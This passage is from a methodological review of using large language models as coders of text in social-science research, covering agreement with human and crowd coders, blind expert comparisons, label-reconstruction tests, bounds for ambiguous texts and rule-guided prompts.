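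The codebooks are another weak point. Nakamura and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to help reconstruct them from the published articles, and a codebook drafted with a model's help may suit models. So they repeated the exercise on three other datasets with detailed instructions from earlier researchers, and the stronger models still did well. GPT-5.5 agreed with the original coders at 0.44 on a task with three categories, where those coders agreed with one another at 0.45. The figures were 0.54 and 0.56 for nostalgic rhetoric. GPT-5.5 matched the original labels at 0.64 on 12 types of political violence in Pakistan, while Nakamura and colleagues matched them at only 0.46.

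### Empathy, where experts differ by question

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether expert agreement predicts how well a model will do. Three communication experts, all authors of the paper, read 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another responds. They rated the responses on 21 qualities from four published or new rating schemes. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same responses, with three scored examples in its prompt, and crowd workers' ratings were already available for most of the conversations. The table shows agreement on a selection of the qualities, measured by kappa with quadratic weights.

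| Quality | Between experts (median pair) | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrase | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

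Across the 21 qualities, expert-expert kappa and expert-model kappa correlated at 0.67. For crowd workers, the correlation was only 0.17. Experts agreed most, both with each other and with the model, on things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less when they had to infer whether the responder had understood.

With 21 qualities, the 95% interval around the 0.67 correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.85, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain. However, the model's worst failure was on dismissing emotions, where expert agreement was moderate, so a researcher who relied on that agreement would have missed the failure. Expert agreement helps a researcher guess which codes a model will handle well, but each code still needs its own check.

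The median expert-model kappa was 0.60, against 0.58 between experts, but this comparison slightly favors the model. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than one person's ratings, while they compared the experts with one another individually. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a fourth expert of the same quality would reach about 0.68 against the combined rating. The model is therefore good, but probably somewhat worse than another expert. Kumar and colleagues also expect that experts who had trained together would agree more than these three did.

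### Crowd workers and outsourced coders

Recent comparisons with cheaper human coders nearly all favour the models. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 146 students at a Spanish university on 210 Spanish news articles about local government debt. The coders had to list and count the municipalities in each article, decide whether it criticised the local government, and identify the source and target of any criticism. The researchers used their own codes, which they had settled by discussion, as the benchmark.

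All four models beat the students on all five tasks, and they did better on difficult articles than the students did on easy ones. The whole job cost between $0.20 and $8.53 per model. The students were a stronger comparison group than most crowd workers, since nearly all were Spanish citizens and each had to pass attention checks. But they worked for course credit, and half finished three articles and all 15 answers in about 17 minutes. On the first three tasks, the best models matched the benchmark on at least 70% of articles and the students did not. The authors had matched one another on 82% to 91% in their first round, so even the best models were somewhat behind them.

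Nakamura and colleagues paid 165 American crowd workers to code 20 texts each with the same codebooks. On the easy texts that the outside specialists had also coded, the crowd workers matched the specialists 68% of the time, compared with 90% for the models. The crowd workers matched one another on only 60% of these texts, so many of the workers were probably not reading carefully. On the hard texts, oddly, the crowd workers matched the specialists more often than the models did (66% against 56%), but with ten texts per study this may well be chance.

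In the empathy study, the median kappa between crowd workers and experts was 0.33, and the crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. Training doesn't seem to have solved the problem, because the workers who rated one of the four sets of conversations received up to an hour of it and still fell short of the agreement among experts on some straightforward questions.

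For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had shared their problems, as well as from experts and the crowd. On six of nine qualities, the crowd's ratings were closer to these people's own than the experts' were, with median kappas of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the people who shared their problems were both being generous. But if the construct is how supported a person feels, that person's rating is arguably a better reference than an expert's, and agreement with experts would be the wrong test of a model.

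Showing that a model beats crowd workers is useful mainly to a researcher who would otherwise have hired crowd workers. Using crowd workers as the human annotators in the alternative annotator test makes the test easier to pass for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Whether the study's conclusions survive

Economists who run experiments often let participants message one another, for instance to make a promise before a game that depends on trust, and then code the messages to see whether they affect behaviour. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, set two conditions for using a model to code messages. Its codes must differ from human codes no more than two independent human codings differ from each other, and the study's conclusions must stay the same. They call a method that meets both conditions "reliable", a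 broader meaning than repeatability.

Baranski and colleagues applied the standard to three published experiments with 16 categories in all. Three new research assistants recoded the messages from each experiment, and the original codes served as an independent human coding. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek coded each message five times, and the researchers took the majority. The average kappa was 0.750 between the models and the new assistants, and 0.682 between the new assistants and the original coders. The original coders had worked with different instructions, which may have lowered the second figure, so the researchers also compared individual coders who had received the same materials. Kappa was 0.668 between pairs of assistants and 0.681 between an assistant and a model.

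The researchers partly rely on tests that found no significant difference. On average, the share of messages in each category differed by 4.2 percentage points between the models and the assistants, and by 2.8 between the assistants and the original coders. A test gave p = 0.44, but with only 16 categories it would miss a fairly large difference. The alternative annotator test puts the burden of proof on the model, so the model fails if there is too little data.

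One serious failure also does not show in the averages. In 40% of conversations from a three-player bargaining game, the assistants found talk of a deal that left out one player. The models found it in 20.5%, with a kappa of 0.46, because they did not recognise participants' shorthand for such deals, such as "50-50 me you?". After the researchers explained the shorthand in the prompt, the models found such talk in 43% of conversations and kappa rose to 0.76.

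Baranski and colleagues use a simulation to show why they need the second condition. In it, a human coder identifies the true code of 90% of messages. A model that imitates this coder matches the coder on 82% of messages, as often as a second human would. By the first condition the model is as good as a person, but it matches the truth on only 76% of messages because it adds its own errors to the coder's. When the researchers used the simulated codes to estimate a true effect of 15 percentage points, the typical estimate was about 12 points with the human codes and 8 with the model's. In 36% of the simulated datasets that met the first condition, only one of the two sets of codes gave a significant result.

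This is an extreme case, since models don't normally see a particular coder's decisions. If the model and the human coders each read the text independently and are equally accurate, the first condition guarantees the second on average. Real projects can fall in between, especially when one coder writes the prompt and revises it until the model's codes match their own. In the survey experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the model agreed more with the rater who had written its prompt than with the other rater.

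For the real experiments, Baranski and colleagues repeated 12 statistical tests from the original papers. Results from the models' codes matched those from the assistants' codes on the direction of the effect in all 12 tests and on significance, at the 10% level, in 10. Results from the assistants' codes matched those from the original codes on direction in 11 tests and on significance in 9. In the bargaining game, the original codes showed that deals excluding one player were more likely when the voting players had discussed them (p = 0.036). This result was not significant with the assistants' codes (p = 0.381) and was borderline with the models' codes (p = 0.100).

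## When the human codes are themselves in doubt

The codes from the two human teams led to different conclusions about the bargaining game, so a researcher who checks a model against human codes also has to ask how far to trust the coders.

According to Nakamura and colleagues, when a model and a person code a text differently, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both codes. In one of the United Nations speeches they studied, the speaker calls climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival". The original study counts a speech as treating climate change as a security issue if it describes an existential threat and points to the authority of the Security Council. The speaker doesn't mention the Council, so a coder who applies the definition literally answers no. But most of the texts that the original study counted don't mention the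 Council either, so a coder who follows the study's practice answers yes.

An agreement coefficient counts the disagreement against the model in all three cases. It also misses mistakes that the model and the person share. In an experiment described in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026), ChatGPT and human raters scored daters' attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The model's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it went with slightly more attraction. Exchanging contact details is a noisy measure of attraction, which explains part of the low correlation, but the shared misreading still made the model look better than it was.

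### The argument over the gold standard

In 2023 Petter Törnberg, who had found that GPT-4 was better than experts at labelling political tweets, argued that human coding was no longer an "unquestioned gold standard". *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) objects that such results came from a few tasks, often on public datasets that the models may have memorised. Törnberg's task was also unusual because the answer, the political affiliation of the tweet's author, was on record, so he could show that the experts were wrong. No such record exists for negativity or empathy.

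Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, defend the human benchmark. They assume that a better measurement than the model's exists, such as careful human coding, even if it is expensive. They recommend collecting it for some of the texts and using it to correct the model's errors. This removes errors that only the model makes, but if the human coders share a bias, the corrected estimate will have it too.

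The political scientists James Bisbee and Arthur Spirling first focused on the model's errors. In their 2025 slides, *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, they discuss when researchers need to worry about misclassification and how to correct for it. One of their concerns is that models change quickly, with four new versions of ChatGPT between July 2024 and March 2025. Nakamura and colleagues cite their 2026 working paper, "What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard", for its doubts about human codes and as an example of sensitivity analysis, in which a researcher asks how large and how lopsided the coding errors would have to be to change a conclusion. *AI and Research Methods*, a 2026 survey chapter that Bisbee and Spirling co-wrote, argues that human-coded gold standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks, so researchers need to pay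 more attention to construct validity and robustness.

### A blind comparison of people and models

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested human and model codes the same way, by showing both to an outside expert who didn't know which were which.

The texts were 2,560 messages that schoolteachers and other educators had sent to an AI assistant. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". A message could get any number of codes, though most got one or two. The three human coders had all studied education and practised together in three rounds before coding on their own. Five models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4o) received the full codebook, with descriptions that the human coders had written.

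Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes that both coders assigned divided by the number that either assigned. If a person assigns "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and a model assigns only "Grading", their similarity is 0.5. The measure ignores the 70 or so codes that neither assigned, which would otherwise make any two coders look nearly identical.

The average overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4o to 0.34 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. By the usual standard, the models did much worse than another person would. The comparison slightly favours the people, though, because the 0.52 comes from the roughly 285 messages that all three coders had coded. According to the companion paper, *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026), the coders used these messages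 in their practice rounds, and only one person coded each of the others.

The expert, a researcher with a doctorate in education and experience as a schoolteacher, had taken no part in the coding. For each of 855 pairs of code sets, the expert saw the message and the two sets in random order, then chose one set or judged both or neither adequate. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert chose one set in 515 of these, preferring the person's codes in 265 (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%). The 95% interval for the human share runs from 47% to 56%, so either side could have a small advantage, but one much smaller than the overlap figures suggest.

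The even split is an average over very different models:

| Model | Overlap with people | Share of decisive cases in which the expert preferred the model's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The top three models together won 55% of their cases (with an interval of about 50% to 61%) and the other two won 39%, so a different choice of models would have changed the headline result. Overlap with people separated the stronger models from the weaker ones, so it was still useful for choosing a model. But it was misleading about how the models compare with people.

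Liu and colleagues also ranked all eight coders with the Bradley–Terry model. Claude Opus came first, 0.063 ahead of the best human coder, which means the expert would prefer Opus about 52% of the time. Opus was 0.875 ahead of GPT-4o, which corresponds to 71%.

### Four patterns in single codes

Liu and colleagues then calculated how often the expert preferred the set with a particular code when the other set lacked it.

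| Code | Overlap on this code | Expert preferred the set with the code when only the person had assigned it | When only the model had assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special education | Person and model: 0.53 | 64% | 64% |
| English language arts skills | Two people: 0.48 | 30% | 61% |
| Planning an entire lesson | Two people: 0.50 | 32% | 56% |
| Inquiry and deep questions | Person and model: 0.15 | 23% | 65% |
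| Tiered scaffolding | Person and model: low | 86% | 27% |
| Summative assessments | Person and model: low | 75% | 21% |

For special education, people and models often agreed, and the expert had no preference when they disagreed. This is the case where the usual check works, and Liu and colleagues consider such codes safe to automate.

For language arts skills and lesson planning, the human coders agreed with one another fairly well, but the expert sided with the models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared too narrow a reading of the codes and left them out too often. That explains why the expert agreed with the models' additions, but not why the expert also rejected about 70% of the codes that only the human coder had assigned. Those rejections suggest that people sometimes used the codes where they didn't belong.

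For 12 codes, including "Inquiry and deep questions", people and models rarely agreed and the expert preferred the models' coding. A researcher who looked only at agreement would have assigned these codes to people.

The expert strongly preferred the human coding to the models' on 15 codes, including tiered scaffolding (adapting a task to students at different levels) and summative assessments. These two codes depend on a teaching purpose that the message implies but does not state, and the models assigned them too freely.

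### How much one expert can settle

The study depends on one expert's judgment, and an expert who chose at random would also have split evenly between people and models. This expert clearly didn't choose at random, because the five models differ by more than chance would produce (p is about 0.003 by a simple test). But any randomness in the expert's choices pulls every result towards 50%, so the true differences between coders may be larger than reported.

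The expert may also have had preferences that another expert wouldn't share. The three strongest models assigned 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for people, while GPT-4o left 41% of messages without a code. An expert who preferred more codes per message would produce much the same ranking. The human coders had agreed in their practice rounds on how to treat borderline cases, so coding that looked too narrow to an outsider may have followed a deliberate rule.

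The expert chose a side in 94% of pairs and called both sets adequate in only 3%. This looks surprisingly confident, given that the political scientists in the study by Nakamura and colleagues agreed with one another on only 60% of the texts on which the models disagreed. Without a second expert, we can't tell whether one set was usually better or whether the expert just preferred one of two defensible sets.

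The evidence for single codes is much weaker than for the overall result. A typical code had only 18 contested cases, and a rate of 61% in 18 cases has an interval of about 36% to 83%. If people had added the code in nine of those cases and models in the other nine, and the expert had no real preference, the two rates would still differ by 30 points or more for about one code in four. Some of the 27 codes that Liu and colleagues assign to "LLM-preferred" or "human required" are probably there by chance. The expert also judged whole sets of codes, so a code could win or lose because of the others in its set.

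Liu and colleagues accept that a different expert might have sided with the human coders, and they fairly conclude only that agreement and quality can diverge. They could have learned much more with little extra work by having two more experts judge about 100 of the same pairs.

### Rebuilding a text from its label

Blind verification still relies on a person, who may be as fallible as the coders. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a test that needs no human codes. If a label captures what a text is like, a model should be able to write similar texts from the label.

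Suppose a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report as negative. The researcher asks the model for 100 new passages with negative sentiment and the same type, subject and length. An embedding model then turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that are similar in meaning. The researcher calculates the average similarity between the original passage and the new ones:

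τ = (1/N) × Σ cos(y, ŷᵢ)

Here y is the original, ŷᵢ is one of the N new passages, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. To find out how high τ should be, the researcher repeats the calculation many times with newly written negative passages in place of the original. If the original's τ is among the lowest 5% of these values, the researcher rejects the label.

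For the bank passage, the label "negative" narrowly passed, with a τ of 0.623 against a cut-off of 0.620. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labeled the passage as discussing investments, which it doesn't. That label failed, with a τ of 0.545 against a cut-off of 0.590.

Using a model to check itself is circular, so Hansen requires two other checks. The model has to give at least 90% of the new passages the label it wrote them for, and passages written for different labels have to be clearly different. Without the second check, a model would pass if it labelled a cheerful text negative and wrote cheerful texts for every label.

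A model that consistently swapped positive and negative, in both reading and writing, would pass every part of the test. Hansen considers this very unlikely, and for plain sentiment it is. A milder mismatch is more plausible, for example if a researcher defines negativity as a hostile tone but the model treats any bad news as negative. The model would label a neutral report of a flood as negative, and when asked for negative articles it would write about floods. The label would pass although it doesn't fit the researcher's definition, because the test checks only whether the model uses the label consistently.

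Hansen tried six tasks on five passages, and 21 of the 30 labels passed the test. All five labels passed for simple sentiment, but only two passed for whether a passage was clear or vague. The test also rejected some sensible labels, such as "technological developments" for an earnings call that discusses technology.

Hansen then compared the test with human labels for 200 sentences from financial news. The human annotators had agreed unanimously on half of them. Dropping the sentences that failed the preliminary checks left 166. The model disagreed with the human label on 36 of these, all of which people had labelled neutral. One of the 36 reported restructuring costs of about €30 million, and the model labelled it negative. The annotators were supposed to judge the likely effect on the share price, so there is a good argument for the model's label.

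Hansen takes such examples as evidence that models detect things people miss. But the test does not separate good labels from bad ones very well. When the model called a sentence positive and people agreed, the label passed in 31 of 50 cases (62%). When people called the sentence neutral, the model's label passed in 16 of 31 (52%). These rates are too close to show whether the model or the people were right when they disagreed.

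The test also doesn't work for some kinds of code. A model may recognise hate speech but refuse to write it, and a label for a minor feature of a text doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the text. The test is most useful as an inexpensive warning when no trustworthy human codes exist.

### Splitting a construct into questions

Pita proposes "grain calibration", a method for examining how a model arrives at a code. The researcher splits the construct into the parts that its theory requires and turns each part into a yes/no question. For the moral concern that psychologists call care, the questions are whether the text mentions suffering or vulnerability, whether a living being's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on the suffering. The model answers each question and quotes the words that support its answer.

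A stated formula, such as a logistic regression, then combines the answers into a code. The researcher uses human codes to estimate each question's weight and compares the weights with the theory. If nearly all the weight is on the question about mentions of suffering, the codes depend on vocabulary, however well they match the human ones. The researcher then rewrites the questions and repeats the process.

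Lopsided weights could also expose a problem with the human codes, because coders who reacted only to words like "harm" would produce the same pattern. But Pita acknowledges that the weights alone can't show whether the people or the model's answers are at fault. A small weight may also mean only that two questions nearly always get the same answer. Pita presents no data, and a planned follow-up paper will try the method on moral concerns.

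### Bounds for texts with no single right code

None of these methods helps with a text that really does allow both codes. Nakamura and colleagues suggest leaving such texts open and reporting a range. Suppose that 25 of 100 texts are clearly positive, 65 are clearly negative and 10 are ambiguous. If all the ambiguous texts are negative, the positive share is 25%, and if all are positive, it is 35%. The researcher reports 25% to 35%. In general, for the share θ:

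(1/N) × Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ ≤ θ ≤ (1/N) × Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ + Aᵢ]

Aᵢ is 1 if text i is ambiguous and 0 otherwise, and Ŷᵢ is the text's code. Many codebooks have coders enter 0 for unclear cases instead of recording the ambiguity. This may raise agreement, but it presents the lowest possible figure, 25%, as the only one.

People can't check every text in a large corpus for ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues therefore have several models code all the texts and use disagreement among the models to estimate the share that is ambiguous. A person then reviews a random subset to correct the estimate. If the models disagree on 15% of the corpus and on 30 of 200 reviewed texts, but the reviewer finds only 20 of the 200 ambiguous, the estimate falls from 15% to 10%.

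The basic bounds assume that the codes for the clear texts are correct, and they don't include sampling error. They also depend on which texts the reviewer considers ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to call a text ambiguous when in doubt, because missing an ambiguous text can make the bounds too narrow, while treating a clear text as ambiguous only makes them wider than necessary.

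They applied the method to 4,525 passages from the United Nations speeches to estimate which countries treat climate change as a security issue. The three authors reviewed 200 passages and found 24 of them ambiguous. A regression on the models' codes gave fairly precise estimates, and so did a standard correction that treats the human majority code as the truth. The bounds were much wider, and some defensible codings of the ambiguous passages reversed the sign of an estimated coefficient.

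Such wide bounds are easy to get when a study compares groups. If 12% of the passages in each of two groups are ambiguous, the difference between the groups can move by up to 12 percentage points in either direction. The extremes require coding every ambiguous passage as positive in one group and negative in the other. But a coder who decided that a threat to human survival is enough, even without the Security Council, would apply that rule to both groups, and much of the effect on the difference would cancel out. Running the analysis once under each consistent reading of the rule gives a narrower, more realistic range. The full bounds are still a useful check, because a conclusion that holds across them doesn't depend on how anyone codes the ambiguous passages.

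## Written rules in the prompt

Some texts allow two codes only because the codebook is incomplete. The United Nations speech about a "grave threat to humankind's survival" was one example, because the coders had no clear rule for passages that describe an existential threat without mentioning the Security Council. Nakamura and colleagues revised the codebook to count such a passage if the speaker also presents the threat as urgent. A researcher can put the same rule in a model's prompt.

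A rule-guided prompt does this throughout. Besides naming the category, it states what to include, what to exclude and how to decide borderline cases.

### From a name to a set of rules

Suppose a researcher wants to count negative newspaper articles and starts with the prompt "Is this article negative?" This doesn't specify whether a neutral report of a flood counts. The table improves the prompt one part at a time and gives, for each new part, an invented article whose label that part decides.

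| Added to the prompt | Article it settles | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: "An article is negative if its writer criticises a person or an organisation." | A neutral report of a flood | 0 |
| Inclusion rule: "Count criticism that the writer only implies." | "The minister promised forty new trains. Six have arrived." | 1 |
| Exclusion rule: "Do not count criticism that the writer only quotes." | A report that an opposition leader called the minister a disgrace | 0 |
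| Borderline rule: "If the writer both praises and criticises, decide by the headline." | A column that praises the minister's rail plan and attacks the housing plan, headed "Housing plan fails tenants" | 1 |
| Output format: "Return only 1 or 0, or 9 if there is no article." | A page with nothing but a notice that the article is for subscribers | 9 |
| Example: "Another triumph for the ministry: the lift now works on Tuesdays." Code: 1 | Other sarcastic praise | 1 |

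The definition doesn't settle how to code the article about trains, which contains no word of blame. The inclusion rule does, but it would also let a coder argue that a writer who quotes an insult implies agreement with it, so the exclusion rule is needed. Deciding mixed columns by the headline is arbitrary, but any two coders will do it the same way. The output format stops the model from returning "somewhat negative" or a paragraph of explanation. Sarcasm comes last because it is easier to show than to define.

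Each rule also defines part of the construct being measured. A researcher studying how hostile the news feels to readers would want to count quoted insults, so this prompt would give the wrong codes for that study, even if the coders agreed closely.

Examples help most when they are close to a category's boundary. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, describe a codebook for what tutors do in mathematics lessons. Each entry has an explanation, clear examples, clear non-examples, similar-looking cases that don't qualify, and borderline cases that do.

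### Evidence that clearer rules help

Nakamura and colleagues tested a clearer codebook on one of their 14 tasks. Coders had to decide whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises was mainly about the opponent's politics or about military matters. With the first codebook, the three human coders reached an alpha of only 0.27. One of them then revised it to include more explicit rules, such as counting a text as political if its main point is political, even when it mentions military causes.

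The three people and 13 models all recoded the same 100 texts. Alpha among the human coders rose to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with them. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small models from 2024, got worse, which may be because the longer instructions were too complex for them to apply consistently.

The human gain is hard to interpret by itself because the coders were seeing the texts for a second time, one of them had written the new rules, and nobody recoded the texts with the old codebook for comparison. A smaller test avoids these problems by randomly assigning crowd workers to the original codebook (10 workers) or the revision (12 workers), with the same 20 texts. With the revision, the chance that two workers would disagree about a text fell from 42% to 29%, which is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.005). Workers' agreement with the three authors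 rose from 60% to 66%, but that gain could be luck.

It is also unclear which change helped. In the paper's appendix, the original and revised codebooks for this task have the same definition and rules. The only visible difference is that the revision adds four sample passages, two political and two military. The rules printed for the original are much longer than the ten-word limit the authors set for each rule, so the appendix probably contains the revised rules twice. If it doesn't, the improvement came from the examples.

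A second experiment, by Nakamura and colleagues, tested every combination of six prompt parts, each either included or left out. This gave 64 prompts for each of the 14 tasks, which they ran on seven open models. Including classification rules raised the models' average agreement with people by about 3 percentage points, more than any other part. A list of related terms added 1.6 points, a definition 0.6, and a description of the study and its data 0.3. The other two parts, giving the model a role and asking it to reason step by step, are covered under prompt wording below.

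Three points is a small difference, but it is an average over all 14 tasks, including easy ones, and nearly all the rules were only about ten words long. The experiment therefore shows little about what a page of careful rules would do. It also tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters, and the largest models may respond differently.

Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, found much larger gains. They tried SILICON, their procedure for LLM annotation, on seven cases from management research. In four of these cases, three research assistants per task developed the guidelines themselves. These four cases contained six tasks, including sorting business proposals by purpose and finding the point at which a customer-service dialogue breaks down. The other three cases used published guidelines, so the evidence on refinement comes from the six tasks.

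The assistants coded a sample independently, measured their agreement, discussed the disagreements in documented meetings and rewrote the guidelines. They repeated this with fresh texts until they reached the target agreement at the first attempt. GPT-4o then coded the texts twice, once with the refined guidelines and once with unrefined "one-shot" guidelines. Refinement raised GPT-4o's kappa with the assistants' majority code by 0.1 to 0.5 on all six tasks. The largest gains were on two dialogue tasks where kappa had started below 0.1.

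The comparison favours the refined guidelines, because the assistants had used them to produce the reference codes. A model given the older guidelines was judged against a definition it had not received. Cheng and colleagues chose this design so that both sets of guidelines would be tested against the same codes. The comparison shows that the refined text conveyed the assistants' concept much better, which is what a researcher needs from a prompt, but it can't show that the concept was right.

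Even the refined guidelines were incomplete. Three other research assistants, who had not helped write them, coded the same texts using only the written version. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.23 when classifying what a speaker in a dialogue intends, compared with 0.61 for the assistants who had developed the guidelines. All the models agreed more with the new assistants than with the original ones, by 0.16 to 0.23.

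Cheng and colleagues attribute this pattern to mistakes that the models and the outsiders share. But the models and the outsiders had read the same text, while the developers had spent several rounds settling cases together. The paper also raises the possibility that the developers were applying unwritten rules. If so, the remedy is to find those rules and add them to the guidelines, since neither the model nor a new coder can guess them.

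### Studies in which the prompt hardly mattered

Other researchers have changed the prompt and seen little effect. Keith, Pavlik and colleagues, in *Comparing Zero-Shot Large Language Model Prompting with Human Coding of Theory Concepts*, used 67 student papers on four theories of crime. For each of 30 concepts, such as "attachment" in social control theory, four people had coded whether the student listed it, tried to define it and defined it correctly. Four models then did the same coding with five kinds of prompt:

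- a basic prompt that named the concept, the theory and the task
- the basic prompt plus a role, that of a teaching assistant
- the basic prompt plus the name of the theorist
- the basic prompt plus a correct definition of the concept
- the basic prompt plus rules, such as giving no credit for a quotation without an explanation

The researchers added up the concepts in each paper and correlated the models' totals with the human ones. The choice of prompt made no significant difference overall (p = 0.14). The largest gap between two prompts was about the same as the gap between r = 0.67 and r = 0.72. The task and the model both mattered far more. The average r was 0.75 for listing a concept and 0.56 for judging whether a definition was correct. The estimated error rate was 13% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 26% for GPT-4.1 Mini, the cheapest of the four models.

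The prompt did affect how generous the models were. With the basic prompt, they credited students with more concepts than people did, by 14% of the possible total on average. Adding the definition cut this to 8%, partly because Claude Sonnet 4 then credited too few concepts, which offset some of the other models' generosity in the average. With the rules, the excess was 16%, which is not very surprising because several of the rules were lenient. For example, a quotation or a relevant example was enough to count as an attempt to define a concept.

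Definitions and rules seemed to help a little with judging correctness but to hurt with listing. A model given a correct definition when it only has to find a mention may start looking for the definition instead.

The design limits what the study can show about rules. The researchers never tested a full rule-guided prompt that combined the definition with the rules. Adding up the concepts also hides errors, because a model that credits one wrong concept and misses another gets the right total. The researchers also didn't record how often the human coders disagreed. If people often disagreed about whether a definition was correct, even perfect rules in the prompt could not have raised r much above 0.56.

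The medical study has an even narrower basis. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026), six models marked 902 answers to 12 exam questions on liver and digestive diseases as 0, 0.5 or 1. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the majority mark of three doctors at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, close to the 0.90 to 0.92 between pairs of doctors. According to the abstract, agreement "did not correlate with prompt design choices".

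Those choices were the number of sample answers in the prompt, which ranged from one to ten, and the minimum number of words a full-mark answer needed, which is more a feature of the question than of the prompt. Every prompt also contained the question, the scoring rubric, at least one correct answer and any grading guidelines, so the study did not compare prompts with and without rules.

The correlations were also calculated across questions, so the sample was at most 12, and the reported p-values are consistent with a sample of 10. For the combined vote of the three best models, the correlation between agreement and the number of examples was 0.56, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.92, which is compatible with both no effect and a very strong one. The number of examples was not assigned at random, so questions with more examples may also have differed in other ways.

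In the same paper, four of the five questions on which the doctors agreed least were also among the worst for the two best models. These were not the questions with the longest or most varied answers, and Sidali and colleagues suspect that some questions or grading guidelines were too imprecise.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
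| Nakamura and colleagues, revised codebook | The codebook for both people and models | The texts | Human alpha up from 0.27 to 0.64, with most recent models improving too |
| Nakamura and colleagues, 64 prompts | Short rules present or absent | The human codes | Agreement up about 3 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Unrefined or refined guidelines | The human codes, made with the refined guidelines | Kappa up 0.1 to 0.5 |
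| Keith and colleagues | One addition to a basic prompt | Concept, theory and task; the human codes | No significant change in r |
| Sidali and colleagues | Number of examples; length of answer required | Rubric and sample answers | No clear correlation |

These results are compatible, since rules should help when they contain a decision that the model couldn't work out from the category's name. "Attachment" in social control theory has a textbook meaning, and the models' training text probably includes many explanations of it. But the meaning of "political content" in a Cold War memo depends on how the researchers define it. One sentence can be enough to state that definition, which even a long prompt may omit.

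When people also recode the texts with the revised codebook, the models' agreement with them improves for two reasons. The better rules make the models' codes more consistent with the definition and the human codes less noisy. If alpha behaves roughly like a correlation, the highest agreement a perfect coder could reach with one person in the Cold War task rose from about 0.52 to 0.80, the square roots of 0.27 and 0.64. Some of the models' gain would therefore have appeared even if their codes had stayed the same. Comparing the models' old codes with the new human codes would show how much.

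In the essay study and the experiment with 64 prompts, the human codes didn't change, so only the models' codes could improve. The small effects in these two studies are therefore a fairer estimate of how much editing a prompt can help when the codebook is already final. A researcher with a final codebook should copy its rules into the prompt and then spend time comparing models, but one whose human coders agree at 0.27 has to fix the codebook first.

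### Writing rules from errors

Researchers rarely think of all the rules in advance. They find the missing ones by testing a draft prompt and looking for a common cause behind the cases where the model's codes differ from the human codes. For example, if the model keeps marking articles as negative because they quote angry people, the prompt is missing a rule to exclude quotations.

This requires human codes to check against. He and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 20 people repeatedly revised a labelling prompt without any reference codes. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved its accuracy. They also cite research showing that people without AI expertise tend to generalise too much from a single failure.

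That tendency leads to overfitting, in which a rule fits the development sample but not the rest of the corpus. Suppose the model wrongly marks four articles in the sample as negative, all of them court reports with "accused" in the headline. The researcher adds a rule that such articles are not negative, which removes the four disagreements. In the rest of the corpus, the same rule would wrongly exclude from the negative category columns in which the writer accuses a minister of lying. The broader rule about quoted criticism would have corrected the same four articles without excluding those columns. Both rules score the same on the development sample, so the researcher can't use it to tell which is better.

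Bunt, Goddard and colleagues, in *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, split their data to guard against overfitting. They had GPT-4o find reported speech in online diaries, requests for clarification in Reddit conversations and descriptions of harm in complaints to British hospitals. For each task, they developed three types of prompt on one third of 1,500 hand-coded texts, then tested the final prompts once on the other two thirds.

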